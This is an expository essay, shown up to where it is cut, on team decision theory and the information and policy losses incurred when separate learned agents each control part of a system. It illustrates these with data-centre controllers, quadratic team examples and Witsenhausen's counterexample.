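# Team theory and what is lost when separate AI agents each control part of one system

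## What it means for divided control to lose performance

Team theory is the part of decision theory that studies people or machines that want the same outcome but do not all know the same things. The economist Jacob Marschak introduced its basic elements in the 1950s, and Roy Radner gave it a mathematical form. *Team Decision Problems* circulated as a discussion paper (Radner and Marschak, 1955) and was published in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. Their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. Control engineers have since applied the theory to sensor networks, traffic and groups of vehicles, where no single controller has all the measurements.

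A data centre is a convenient modern case. Naug, Guillen and colleagues, in *SustainDC*, a simulated data centre that they published in 2024 for testing learned controllers, split the running of the site among three agents. In the formal statement of the problem, the split looks like this:

| Agent | What it observes | What it chooses every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Time, carbon intensity of the grid, incoming jobs, backlog of postponable jobs | Hold postponable jobs back, run the immediate ones, or run as many as possible |
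| Cooling | Time, outdoor and room temperature, energy use of the cooling and the servers, carbon intensity | Lower, keep or raise the cooling setpoint |
| Battery | Time, its own charge, carbon intensity | Charge, hold or discharge |

All three choices affect the same objective, which is to minimize total CO2 emissions over 31 days. At each step, the simulation adds up the energy that goes to the cooling, the servers and the battery, and multiplies the sum by the carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 emitted per unit of electricity. The choices also interact. Jobs that the scheduler releases heat the room, and the energy needed to remove that heat depends on the weather, but the scheduler does not observe the temperature. The cooling agent does, but it cannot see the backlog, so it cannot tell that a burst of jobs is coming.

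One controller with all of these readings could time the jobs and the cooling together. How much more carbon do three separate agents emit than that controller would? And how much of the excess comes from dividing the information, rather than from agents that perform poorly?

### Teams and information structures

A *team* consists of several decision makers who share one objective but act on their own observations. Each member follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. The *information structure* specifies who observes what and when, and whose actions affect whose observations. A team is dynamic if one member's decision affects another's information, as *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) explains; otherwise it is static. The data centre's agents form a dynamic team because the scheduler's jobs affect the room temperature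 that the cooling agent reads.

The information structure is at least as much a design choice as a fact about the hardware. *Carbon Footprint Reduction for Sustainable Data Centers in Real-Time* (Sarkar, Naug and colleagues, 2024) simulates a different data centre with the same three roles. Its scheduler can read the data centre's temperature, its energy use and the battery's charge, none of which is available to the scheduler in the table above.

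In *Static LQG Teams with Countably Infinite Players*, Mahajan, Martins and Yüksel require the members of a team to share an objective and to agree on the system, including the probabilities of events they cannot observe. Without both kinds of agreement, the members are playing a game, and differences in their interests or beliefs may lead them to make conflicting decisions.

The early literature deliberately set aside the possibility that team members pursue different goals. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied how the managers of several enterprises should share a scarce resource when they can exchange only a few messages. They described each manager as "a computer to be programmed to respond to specified information inputs", and the designer as a systems engineer who wants the highest output from the whole. This was plainly an idealisation of a firm,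 and Groves noted in separate work on incentives that employees may pursue goals quite different from the organisation's. The description is close to literally true of software agents, provided that their training gives them the common objective.

### Three costs and two losses

Write x for the state of the world, y₁, …, yₙ for the observations of n agents, u₁, …, uₙ for their actions, and c(x, u₁, …, uₙ) for the resulting cost. Lower is better throughout. The *centralised optimum*, C, is the lowest expected cost reachable by one controller that has every agent's observations. The *team optimum*, T, is the lowest expected cost reachable when each agent must act on its own observations:

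C = min E[c(x, u₁, …, uₙ)], where each uᵢ may depend on all of y₁, …, yₙ

T = min E[c(x, u₁, …, uₙ)], where each uᵢ may depend on yᵢ alone

Let A be the expected cost of the policies actually in use, whatever produced them. The total shortfall of the divided system is A − C, and adding and subtracting T splits it in two:

A − C = (T − C) + (A − T)

The difference T − C is the *information loss*, and A − T is the *policy loss*. Neither can be negative. A central controller could run any team policy by using only yᵢ to choose agent i's action, so its minimum C cannot exceed T. The policies in use are among those over which T is the minimum, so A cannot be less than T.

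By the same reasoning, extra information never raises the best achievable cost, because an agent can always ignore it. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) makes this point with the proviso that the new information must not displace the old. In its example, two sensors have independent signals, and the task is to estimate the current average of the two. One fresh reading predicts that average better than a pair of old readings once the pair is older than about 0.35 of the signals' coherence time, the time scale on which old readings lose their predictive value. A real central controller often has to wait for its data. If it acts on old readings while the local agents act on fresh ones, it is not the controller that defines C, and the divided system may outperform it.

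Afshari and Mahajan's *Static teams with common information* works through a problem in which four agents each estimate an unknown quantity x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent reads x plus independent noise, also of variance 1. The agents are arranged in a ring, and the cost is the sum of their four squared errors plus a penalty for each neighbouring pair, equal to the squared difference between the pair's estimates. Under the best team policy, each agent's estimate is a quarter of its reading, and the expected cost is T = 3. A controller with all four readings would give every agent the same estimate, one fifth of their sum. That leaves no disagreement and an expected squared error of 1/5 per agent, so C = 0.8. The information loss, T − C, is 2.2.

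Suppose now that each agent reports its own best guess at x, which is half of its reading. No agent could estimate x more accurately from its own reading alone. But the guesses scatter too widely around the ring, and the expected cost is 4, the same as if every agent ignored its sensor and answered zero. The policy loss is 1 and the total shortfall is 3.2. Better policies can recover that 1, but recovering any of the other 2.2 requires changing who observes what. Afshari and Mahajan consider adding a fifth reading of the same quality that goes to all four agents, which lowers the team optimum from 3 to 12/7, or about 1.71. They define the value of the extra channel as the difference between the two team optima, as Groves and Radner do for the value of communication.

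Groves and Radner maximise payoffs, as most work on learning agents maximises rewards. Setting cost equal to minus reward converts costs to rewards. The centralised optimum is then the central controller's highest expected reward, and the information loss is that reward minus the team's highest expected reward. The conversion preserves differences, but percentages may change. For example, adding 100 points to every reward doesn't change the information loss, but it can make the loss a much smaller share of the total.

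### Why Radner's theorem is not a bound

For static teams with quadratic costs and Gaussian observations, Radner's theorem gives conditions that identify the best team policy, from which its cost, T, can be calculated. Computing C as well and taking the difference gives the exact loss for that problem, but the theorem does not bound what teams lose in general. The loss is zero when each agent already observes everything that bears on its own decision, and multiplying the cost function by ten multiplies the loss by ten, so the loss has no universal upper bound and no universal lower bound above zero.

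The information loss of a particular problem is a lower bound on the shortfall of any policies that respect its information structure, however well they are trained. No training method will get the four estimators below an expected cost of 3. If an experiment reliably measured 2.5, the first thing to look for would be an information leak, perhaps through a shared log or message channel missing from the model of the system.

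### What experiments measure instead

Experimenters seldom know C or T. Naug and colleagues list the lack of an oracle for the best possible result among SustainDC's limitations. Their comparison of "single" with multiple agents does not provide that result either, because their single agent is one learned component alongside two that follow fixed rules, not one controller that reads everything. Sarkar and colleagues report a 14.5% cut in carbon emissions compared with an industry-standard rule-based controller. This result is useful to an operator, but it does not measure either loss.

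The usual substitute for C is a central controller trained on the same task. Call its expected cost L. An experiment that compares the divided agents with it measures

A − L = (T − C) + (A − T) − (L − C)

or the information loss, plus the policy loss, minus the central controller's own shortfall. If that shortfall is larger than the policy loss of the divided agents, the measured gap understates the information loss. If it is larger than both losses together, the gap turns negative and dividing control appears to help. In the ring of estimators, a central controller with a trained cost of 3.5 would make the gap between it and the agents with a cost of 4 look like 0.5, when the information loss alone is 2.2.

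*Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) gives the standard view that a central learner, which treats all the agents as one big agent, in theory converges to the globally optimal behaviour. In practice, the size of the joint problem makes this difficult. With four agents that each have four actions and five possible observations, one controller must choose among 256 joint actions at every step and handle 625 possible joint observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the central policies as a far larger and richer class than the decentralised ones, which is why a central controller can often do much better, and presumably also why good central policies are hard to find. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) also warned that joint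 learning runs into exponentially growing action spaces and can settle on suboptimal policies.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two predators learned to chase two prey on a grid. Independent learners each kept a table of values for their own five moves, while a central learner kept one table for its pair's 25 joint moves. The central learner did worse on both grid sizes, both as predator and as prey, and its predators took up to 18.2 more steps to capture the prey. Every agent sees all four positions, so pooling observations adds nothing. Against any given prey, the information loss is therefore zero and the whole gap comes from learning. On the larger grid, in 87 to 94% of visits to a state, the highest-valued move in the central table was one the pair had never tried, compared with 51 to 82%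 for the independent learners. On the smaller grid, training for five times as many episodes roughly doubled the gap.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of divided control. The central learner trained on the pair's summed reward, while the independent learners each trained on their own. The "central" predators also still chose their moves separately, each averaging over what its partner might do. When Atif and colleagues had both predators take the best joint move instead, one setting on the small grid improved from 40.8 steps to 23.7, but on the larger grid the predators became slower in every setting.

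Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) had a similar result in *LC-Opt*, a detailed simulation of the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, with around ten thousand groups of servers to cool. They found a single learned agent "ineffective". They found the same of *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which uses all agents' information in training to produce policies that each run on local information only. The component that estimates future reward converged poorly, which they attribute to weak thermal coupling and the large number of states, so they switched to fully independent agents. A chart with the failed central agent as its baseline would have favoured the independent agents, and it could not have shown how much performance is lost when agents have only local information.

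### Assumptions behind the numbers

The split into two losses requires only one cost function, one model of the world for computing expected values, and policies that respect the information structure. Quantifying the two losses in a real system requires more, mainly four further assumptions.

One is that the agents share an objective. SustainDC states a single carbon objective, but by default it rewards its cooling agent for saving energy and its scheduler partly for finishing postponed jobs on time. Even the blended rewards that Naug and colleagues prefer give the most weight to each agent's own reward. Team theory does not cover agents with conflicting objectives.

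The agents must also share a model of the world. An analysis can assume this, but it is less certain to hold for policies that different groups train on different data. The information structure must stay fixed, so that no agent uses a message channel or a common file to gain observations that the analysis assumed it lacked. Someone must also be able to compute the best policies before the system starts. For the ring of estimators, this takes a few linear equations. A team that acts over many steps in a changing state, which its members need not see in full, faces a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Computing the best policies for a Dec-POMDP can be infeasible even when the model is completely known.

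## Static teams: the loss from observations that are not shared

The ring of estimators could be solved with only a few linear equations because of a theorem that Radner published in 1962. The theorem applies to static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another observes. It shows that, when the cost is suitably smooth and convex, the team's policies are optimal if no agent can lower the cost by changing only its own policy. An analyst can therefore check each agent's policy with the others held fixed, instead of comparing every combination of policies.

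### Radner's theorem

A set of policies is a *person-by-person optimum* if no single agent can lower the expected cost by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game whose players all have the same payoff. Every team optimum is a person-by-person optimum, since otherwise one agent could improve on it. The converse can fail because some improvements require two or more agents to change their policies at once.

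Suppose that actions can be any real numbers and that the cost c is differentiable. If agent i cannot improve its policy alone, then for almost every observation yᵢ

E[∂c/∂uᵢ | yᵢ] = 0

at the actions that the policies prescribe. That is, given what agent i has seen, and averaging over what the others may have seen and done, a slightly higher or lower action would not change the expected cost to first order. Policies that satisfy this condition for every agent, at a finite expected cost, are *stationary*.

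Sanjari and Yüksel (2020), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state Radner's theorem for a static team with finitely many members. Stationary policies are team optimal if:

- the cost is convex and differentiable in all the agents' actions taken together, for almost every state of the world;
- the expected cost has a lower bound over all policies;
- the expected cost is "locally finite" at the stationary policies, which means roughly that small changes to them do not make it infinite.

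A convex function has no separate valleys: between any two points, it never rises above the straight line that joins its values there. The proof uses this directly. Take stationary policies γ* and any rival set γ, and let the agents move gradually from one to the other. At stage t, between 0 and 1, agent i takes the action (1 − t)γᵢ*(yᵢ) + tγᵢ(yᵢ). It needs only its own observation to do so, and in a static team the change leaves everyone else's observations as they were. The expected cost is therefore a convex function of t. Its slope at t = 0 is

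Σᵢ E[∂c/∂uᵢ · (γᵢ(yᵢ) − γᵢ*(yᵢ))]

The difference in parentheses depends only on yᵢ, so we can hold yᵢ fixed and average the derivative over everything else first. Stationarity makes that average zero, so the slope at the start is zero. A convex function cannot decrease after a point where its slope is zero, so the rival policies can do no better than γ*.

De Waal and van Schuppen (2000) point out in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* that the theorem can be used both to verify that policies are optimal and to search for them. The agents can take turns choosing their best policy given the others' current policies, until no agent can improve.

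Local finiteness was too restrictive for some applications, so Krainak, Speyer and Marcus relaxed it in 1982. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) restates their version, which requires only that the slope above be zero or positive for every rival with a finite expected cost. For stationary policies, it is enough that each term in the sum has a finite expectation. If the cost is strictly convex, the optimum is also unique. This extended the theory to costs that are exponential functions of a quadratic, which penalise large errors much more heavily than a quadratic cost does.

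These results can show that a candidate set of policies is optimal, but they do not guarantee that an optimal set exists. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) proves existence for several classes of static teams. In one class, the cost function is continuous and bounded, actions are confined to a compact set (for example, a closed interval), and the observations satisfy mild conditions.

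### Why the best rules are often linear

Quadratic costs are convex whenever they penalise every combination of actions, and their derivatives are linear. If the cost is ½ΣᵢΣⱼ Qᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ, where the bᵢ depend on the state of the world, the stationarity condition for agent i becomes

Qᵢᵢuᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Qᵢⱼ E[uⱼ | yᵢ] = E[bᵢ | yᵢ]

The coefficients Qᵢⱼ with i ≠ j measure the *coupling*, which is how much one agent's best action depends on the actions of the others. Agent i therefore has to forecast what the others will do. Their actions depend in turn on their forecasts of agent i, so the reasoning might seem endless.

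The conditions are easier to solve when the variables are Gaussian. If two variables are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the expected value of one given the other is a fixed multiple of the other. If every agent's action is also some unknown multiple of its observation, each term in agent i's condition is a multiple of yᵢ, and matching the multiples gives ordinary linear equations for the unknown coefficients. Their solution defines a stationary set of policies. By Radner's theorem, no other policies can do better, including nonlinear ones. Groves and Radner solved their resource-allocation problem by assuming linear rules, substituting them into the conditions and checking that the resulting equations had a solution.

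The standard argument assumes that the cost and covariance matrices are invertible. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) extends it to matrices that are not, as happens when one sensor duplicates another or some combination of actions costs nothing. A linear solution still exists if the cost cannot fall below zero, but it may no longer be the only one.

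### Two agents on one power supply

Suppose that two agents share a power supply. Agent i would like to raise its consumption above plan by xᵢ, which may be negative, and actually raises it by uᵢ. The cost is

c = (u₁ − x₁)² + (u₂ − x₂)² + λ(u₁ + u₂)²

The first two terms penalise each agent for missing its own target, and the third penalises the strain on the supply. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the coupling. The targets are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and agent i sees only xᵢ.

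Start with a central controller that sees both targets. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

u₁ − x₁ + λ(u₁ + u₂) = 0

u₂ − x₂ + λ(u₁ + u₂) = 0

Adding these equations gives u₁ + u₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/(1 + 2λ). Each agent then falls short of its target by λ(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + 2λ), and substitution gives a cost of λ(x₁ + x₂)²/(1 + 2λ). Since (x₁ + x₂)² averages 2(1 + ρ), the centralised optimum is

C = 2λ(1 + ρ)/(1 + 2λ)

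In the team, agent 1 has to replace u₂ with its forecast:

u₁ − x₁ + λ(u₁ + E[u₂ | x₁]) = 0

Try the linear rule uᵢ = axᵢ for both agents. Agent 1's best forecast of x₂ is ρx₁, so the condition becomes a − 1 + λa(1 + ρ) = 0, and therefore

uᵢ = xᵢ/(1 + λ(1 + ρ))

Agent 2's condition gives the same value of a. The cost is strictly convex, so this is the unique team optimum. Its expected cost is 2(1 − a)² + 2λa²(1 + ρ), which simplifies to 2(1 − a) because λa(1 + ρ) = 1 − a. Hence

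T = 2λ(1 + ρ)/(1 + λ(1 + ρ))

Agents that ignore the coupling set uᵢ = xᵢ. They hit their own targets exactly and pay 2λ(1 + ρ) for the strain on the supply. With λ = 1, the costs are as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Centralised optimum C | Team optimum T | Information loss T − C | Cost if agents ignore the coupling | Their policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
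| 0 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.200 | 3.000 | 1.800 |
| 0.9 | 1.267 | 1.310 | 0.044 | 3.800 | 2.490 |

With uncorrelated targets, agents that ignore the coupling do no better than agents that never move, whose cost is always 2. At a correlation of 0.9, the agents that ignore the coupling do much worse, because they tend to raise their consumption at the same time. An experiment comparing these agents with an ideal central controller would show a gap of 2.53. Less than 2% of that gap would be information loss, and the rest would disappear if the same agents used a better rule with the same observations.

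The agents find that rule quickly if they take turns choosing their best replies. If both start at uᵢ = xᵢ with ρ = 0.9, agent 1's best reply is to cut its multiplier from 1 to 0.05. Agent 2 then replies with 0.48, agent 1 with 0.29 and agent 2 with 0.37. The replies alternate below and above the team optimum of 0.345, getting closer each time.

Training local agents to copy a central controller can leave a policy loss even if they copy it as accurately as their observations allow. With λ = 1, the controller sets u₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/3. If the targets are uncorrelated, agent 1's best estimate of that action from its own observation is 2x₁/3. When both agents act on such estimates, the expected cost is 10/9, compared with 1 for the best team rule, uᵢ = xᵢ/2. The controller can let agent 1 follow its target closely because it makes agent 2 compensate, but agent 2 cannot compensate for a target it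 does not see. Moeller and Krishnamachari warn more generally that when agents with different observations have coupled actions, the best team policy is usually not each agent's estimate of the full-information action.

### When the loss vanishes

Subtracting C from T gives the information loss for the two agents:

T − C = 2λ²(1 − ρ²)/[(1 + 2λ)(1 + λ(1 + ρ))]

The loss is zero if λ = 0, because each agent then needs only its own target. It is also zero if ρ is 1 or −1, because each agent can then work out the other's target from its own. The loss is positive for every other combination, so in this problem a loss requires both coupling and private information.

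Moeller and Krishnamachari's analysis of quadratic teams makes the condition exact. Let dᵢ be the difference between agent i's action under the team optimum and its action under the central controller. In the power-supply problem, the information loss equals

E[d₁² + d₂² + λ(d₁ + d₂)²]

This is zero only if both differences are zero, so the divided team loses nothing exactly when each agent can compute its part of the central controller's decision from its own observation. Geometrically, the team optimum is the projection of the central controller's policy onto the set of policies that the information structure allows. It is the policy in that set closest to the central controller's, with distance measured by the cost function.

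Information loss occurs only if one agent has private information that would change what another should do. On the power supply, such information matters only because of the coupling. Without coupling, it can still matter if an agent's target depends on something that only others observe. In one of Moeller and Krishnamachari's examples, a network of 64 nodes, no node's action affects the cost of another's. A node that sees only its own state still incurs information loss, because its target is a weighted sum of states across the network. So however the agents are trained, removing the coupling in an experiment must bring information loss to zero if every agent observes its own target exactly. Showing every agent the same readings must do so even if they don't observe their targets. In either case, any remaining gap between the divided agents and an ideal central controller is policy loss.

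Correlation is a reliable measure of private information only in the Gaussian case. Suppose that x₁ is still Gaussian but x₂ = (x₁² − 1)/√2. Both targets still have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is zero. However, agent 1 can compute x₂ exactly, and agent 2 can recover the size of x₁ but not its sign. With λ = 1, the stationarity conditions give u₂ = 2x₂/3 and u₁ = x₁/2 − x₂/3, so agent 1's rule is now quadratic in x₁. The team optimum is 5/6, compared with 1 for uncorrelated Gaussian targets, while C is still 2/3. The information loss is therefore half as large, even though the variances and correlation are the same. Radner's theorem still applies because the cost is still convex, but the argument for linear rules no longer holds.

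Linear rules can also arise with non-Gaussian variables. Moeller and Krishnamachari show that in a problem of this type, independent targets give the same linear team rule whatever the shape of their distributions. When the targets are independent, agent 1's forecast of agent 2's action is zero whatever agent 1 observes.

### What one observation is worth

Marschak and Radner used the same calculations to value information. The value of an observation is the amount by which it lowers the team optimum, as with the fifth reading in the ring of estimators. Collecting an observation or sending a message is worthwhile if its value exceeds the cost of providing it.

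In the power-supply problem with λ = 1 and uncorrelated targets, agents with no observations can do no better than stay at zero, at a cost of 2. Giving each agent its own target lowers the cost to 1, and giving both agents both targets lowers it to 2/3. Sharing observations therefore reduces the cost by only 1/3 of the total possible reduction of 4/3, so the agents get three quarters of the benefit of full information without communicating.

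Now suppose agent 2 reports its target to agent 1 but learns nothing in return. The best rules are the ones from the example in which agent 1 could compute x₂, namely u₁ = x₁/2 − x₂/3 and u₂ = 2x₂/3, and the cost is again 5/6. The message therefore lowers the cost by 1/6. Agent 2's rule also changes, from x₂/2 to 2x₂/3, even though agent 2 has learned nothing. It can follow its own target more closely because agent 1 will now offset part of the strain. If only agent 1 adapted to the message and agent 2 kept its old rule, the cost would be 0.875, and the team would get only three quarters of the possible reduction.

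The value of a message also depends on what the other agents know. When the targets are uncorrelated, a second report, in the opposite direction, is worth a further 1/6. But at a correlation of 0.9, the first report is worth about 0.012 and the second adds about 0.032. Someone who tested each channel alone against a baseline with no communication would estimate their combined value at about 0.024, when it is 0.044.

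A useful message can be shorter than the observation behind it. In Groves and Radner's model, a resource manager divides a scarce input among several enterprises, whose own managers make other decisions that affect output. In the single-resource version, each enterprise manager observes two random numbers about production, and the resource manager observes the total supply. The resource manager announces a price, which reveals the supply, and each enterprise manager replies with one number, the quantity that would maximise the enterprise's profit at that price. Groves and Radner prove that this exchange achieves the same expected output as sending the resource manager both observations from every enterprise. The one number already combines the two observations in the way the allocation requires.

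Kriebel (1968), in *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions*, took up quadratic teams as a framework for evaluating information within organisations.

Marschak and Radner also calculated the value of information that arrives late. Moeller and Krishnamachari restate their result for targets that all lose predictability at the same rate. If every reading is d coherence times old, the readings keep a fraction e^(−2d) of their fresh value. For the power-supply agents with λ = 1 and uncorrelated targets, giving both agents both fresh readings is worth 4/3 compared with no readings, and giving each agent only its own fresh reading is worth 1. If the agents must choose between a delayed set of both readings and their own fresh ones, the delayed set is better only while e^(−2d) exceeds 3/4, which means until it is about 0.14 coherence times old. With λ = 10, the stronger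 coupling raises this limit to about 0.88, so it is worth waiting longer for the other agent's reading.

### Where the theorem stops

Differentiability is easy to overlook among Radner's conditions. Suppose that two agents with no uncertainty at all choose settings u₁ and u₂, and that the cost is

3|u₁ − u₂| + |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

This function is convex, but it has a kink wherever the settings match. If both settings are 0, the cost is 2. For every unit that one agent moves alone towards 1, the cost falls by one unit but rises by three because of the mismatch, so neither agent can lower the cost alone. If both move to 1, the cost falls to zero. Every matched pair of settings is a person-by-person optimum. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, from 1959, shows by example how linear programming can find the best team policies for some costs made up of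 flat pieces, as this one is, without relying on each agent's separate optimum.

Many agents choose from a short list of actions rather than a continuous range. For example, each of the three agents in the SustainDC data centre has three options. A smaller example has two agents and a fault that is present half the time. Each agent has an alarm that is right 90% of the time, and the two alarms make errors independently. A repair succeeds only if both agents act. Each agent that acts adds 1 to the team's loss, whether or not there is a fault, and an unrepaired fault adds 4.

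If neither agent ever acts, the expected cost is 2. An agent that starts to act alone adds the cost of its effort and repairs nothing, so never acting is a person-by-person optimum. The agents do better if each acts whenever its own alarm sounds. When there is a fault, both alarms sound with probability 0.81, at a cost of 2. Exactly one sounds with probability 0.18, at a cost of 5, and neither sounds with probability 0.01, at a cost of 4, so the average cost is 2.56. When there is no fault, false alarms cost 0.2 on average. The overall expected cost is 1.38, and none of the 16 pairs of policies has a lower one.

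A central controller that receives both alarms can avoid sending one agent alone. Its best policy is to send both agents when both alarms sound and neither otherwise, which has an expected cost of 1.20. The information loss is therefore 0.18. The policy loss of the agents that never act is 0.62, more than three times as large, even though neither agent could do better by changing its policy alone. Agents that learn by adjusting to each other's current behaviour can stay with such a pair of policies indefinitely.

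The proof of Radner's theorem fails here because there is no option halfway between acting and not acting. Letting the agents act with some probability supplies intermediate values but does not restore convexity, because the chance of a repair depends on the product of the two probabilities. When both probabilities are zero, neither agent gains by raising its own alone, although both would gain by raising them together when their alarms sound. Randomness also cannot lower the team optimum of 1.38. Yüksel and Saldi show that a source of randomness unrelated to the state of the world does not improve the best expected cost of a static team, even if all the agents can observe it.

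De Waal and van Schuppen studied discrete teams because they were interested in computer networks in which each scheduler decides whether to run a task locally or send it to another machine. They warn against solving a continuous version of such a problem and rounding the answer, since the best whole-number actions may be far from the best continuous ones. They replace convexity with *multimodularity*, a related condition for functions of whole numbers. For a class of problems with two agents and three equally likely states, they show in which direction to search for the team optimum from any person-by-person optimum. This result is much weaker than Radner's theorem, since the search has to continue even after neither agent can improve the outcome by changing only its own actions.

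Static teams in general probably have no comparable shortcut. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The information loss is still well defined, as it is for the two agents on the power supply, but computing it may require searching an enormous number of combinations of policies.

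## When one agent's action changes what another sees

Radner's proof requires the agents' observations to stay the same as their policies change gradually from one set to another. In a dynamic team, the observations change too. If agent 2 reads x + u₁, where u₁ is agent 1's action, then changing agent 1's policy changes the distribution of agent 2's readings, and agent 2's actions change with them. Ho and Chu (1972) point out in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* that the expected cost may then no longer be a convex function of the policies, even if the cost is a convex quadratic function of the actions. They add that agent 2's reading may not be Gaussian even when every source of uncertainty is, because agent 1's policy may be nonlinear.

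Radner's theorem and the argument for linear rules therefore no longer apply. Ho and Chu found a condition on the information structure under which both apply again.

### Partially nested information

In Ho and Chu's model, agent i observes

zᵢ = Hᵢξ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼuⱼ

where ξ collects all the uncertain quantities, which are jointly Gaussian, and every agent knows the matrices Hᵢ and Dᵢⱼ. Agent j *precedes* agent i if j's action affects i's observation, either directly or through a chain of other agents. The information structure is *partially nested* if every agent knows whatever was known to the agents that precede it.

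Suppose agent 1 observes ξ₁, and agent 2 observes both ξ₁ and the reading ξ₂ + u₁. The team agrees on its policies in advance, so agent 2 can apply agent 1's rule to ξ₁ to work out u₁, then subtract it from the reading. That leaves ξ₁ and ξ₂, which do not depend on anyone's action. Agent 2 could also recover the reading by adding u₁ back to ξ₂, so the two sets of observations are equally informative. Repeating the argument for each agent in order turns the dynamic team into a static one. If the cost is also strictly convex and quadratic, Radner's theorem applies again, and the team has a unique optimum with linear rules.

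The reduction to a static team requires deterministic policies, but does not itself require a quadratic cost or Gaussian variables. If agent 1 randomises, agent 2 cannot work out agent 1's action from agent 1's observation alone and also needs a record of the action.

Information can arrive late and still be partially nested. In one of Ho and Chu's examples, the controllers of two coupled systems share all their observations after a delay of one step. An action also takes one step to affect the other controller's readings, and by then that controller has received the observations the action was based on. If a third system affects the first only through the second, the delay between the first and third controllers can be two steps and the information will still be partially nested.

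The SustainDC data centre does not meet the condition, because its cooling agent does not see the incoming jobs or the backlog that the scheduler acts on. Giving the cooling agent those two readings would make the structure partially nested, provided the agents also remember their past observations. A designer could then analyse the team as a static one, although the best rules would still not be linear, because each agent chooses from three options.

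Partial nestedness makes the team optimum easier to find, but it does not remove the information loss. In the two-agent example, agent 1 still has to act without knowing ξ₂.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control theorists once conjectured that linear policies were optimal for every team with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian uncertainty. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen disproved this with a problem that has only two controllers and a single number to control.

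The number, called the state, starts at x₀, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then changes as follows:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + v

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and chooses u₁. Controller 2 sees only y, which includes Gaussian noise v with mean 0 and variance 1, and chooses u₂. Their common cost is

E[k²u₁² + x₂²]

Both controllers are meant to bring the final state x₂ close to zero. Controller 1 knows the state but incurs a penalty for moving it, with a weight set by k, while controller 2 can move it without penalty but does not know its exact value. Most studies use k = 0.2 and σ = 5. At these values, controller 1 would incur an average penalty of k²σ² = 1 if it cancelled the state on its own.

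The information structure is not partially nested, because u₁ affects y and controller 2 does not see x₀. If controller 2 saw x₀, it could set u₂ = x₀ while controller 1 did nothing, and the cost would be zero. The centralised optimum C is therefore zero, so the information loss equals the team optimum T.

Suppose first that both rules are linear. If controller 1 keeps a fraction a of the state, so that x₁ = ax₀, the expected cost with the best reply from controller 2 is

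(1 − a)² + 25a²/(25a² + 1)

If controller 1 does nothing (a = 1), the cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. Zhu and Başar (2026) derive the exact minimum, 1 − k² = 0.96, in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. The minimum occurs both at a ≈ 0.958, which leaves the state almost unchanged, and at a ≈ 0.042, which cancels nearly all of it. Halfway between them, at a = 0.5, the cost rises to 1.11, so it is not convex in a.

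Each of the two linear pairs is a person-by-person optimum, even when nonlinear rules are allowed. If controller 2 multiplies its reading by a constant, controller 1 minimises a quadratic cost for each x₀, and its best action is proportional to x₀. If controller 1's rule is linear, y is Gaussian and controller 2's best estimate of x₁ is proportional to y. In a static team with a convex cost, Radner's theorem would guarantee that such a pair is optimal.

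In Witsenhausen's alternative, controller 1 moves the state to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly ever makes one of these values look like the other, so controller 2 can identify the state and cancel it. Its best rule is u₂ = 5 tanh(5y), which is very close to 5 or −5 unless y is near zero. Controller 1's effort adds 0.04 × E[(5 − |x₀|)²], or about 0.4042, to the cost, and the remaining error adds only 0.00002. The total is less than half the cost of the best linear pair.

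Controller 1 is *signalling*, which means choosing an action partly because of what it will reveal to another agent. The squared state has a mean of 25 both before and after controller 1 acts (x₀² and x₁²), so its effort does not bring the state closer to zero on average. When x₀ is 2, controller 1 even pushes the state away from zero, to 5. The effort is worthwhile because controller 2 can remove a state of any size without penalty once it knows the state.

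Signalling does not always require nonlinear rules. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, cite a 1987 result by Bansal and Başar that linear rules are optimal for a family of similar teams if the cost contains no product of the two actions. Witsenhausen's cost does contain one, since expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives the term −2u₁u₂. The two actions are therefore coupled in the cost, and the first also affects what the second controller sees.

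### The search for better policies

Whatever controller 1's rule is, controller 2's best reply is the expected value of x₁ given y, so researchers only have to search for the function that gives x₁ for each x₀. Moving the two levels in to about ±4 reduces the cost to about 0.365. Using more levels reduces it much more, because controller 1 then doesn't have to move the state as far.

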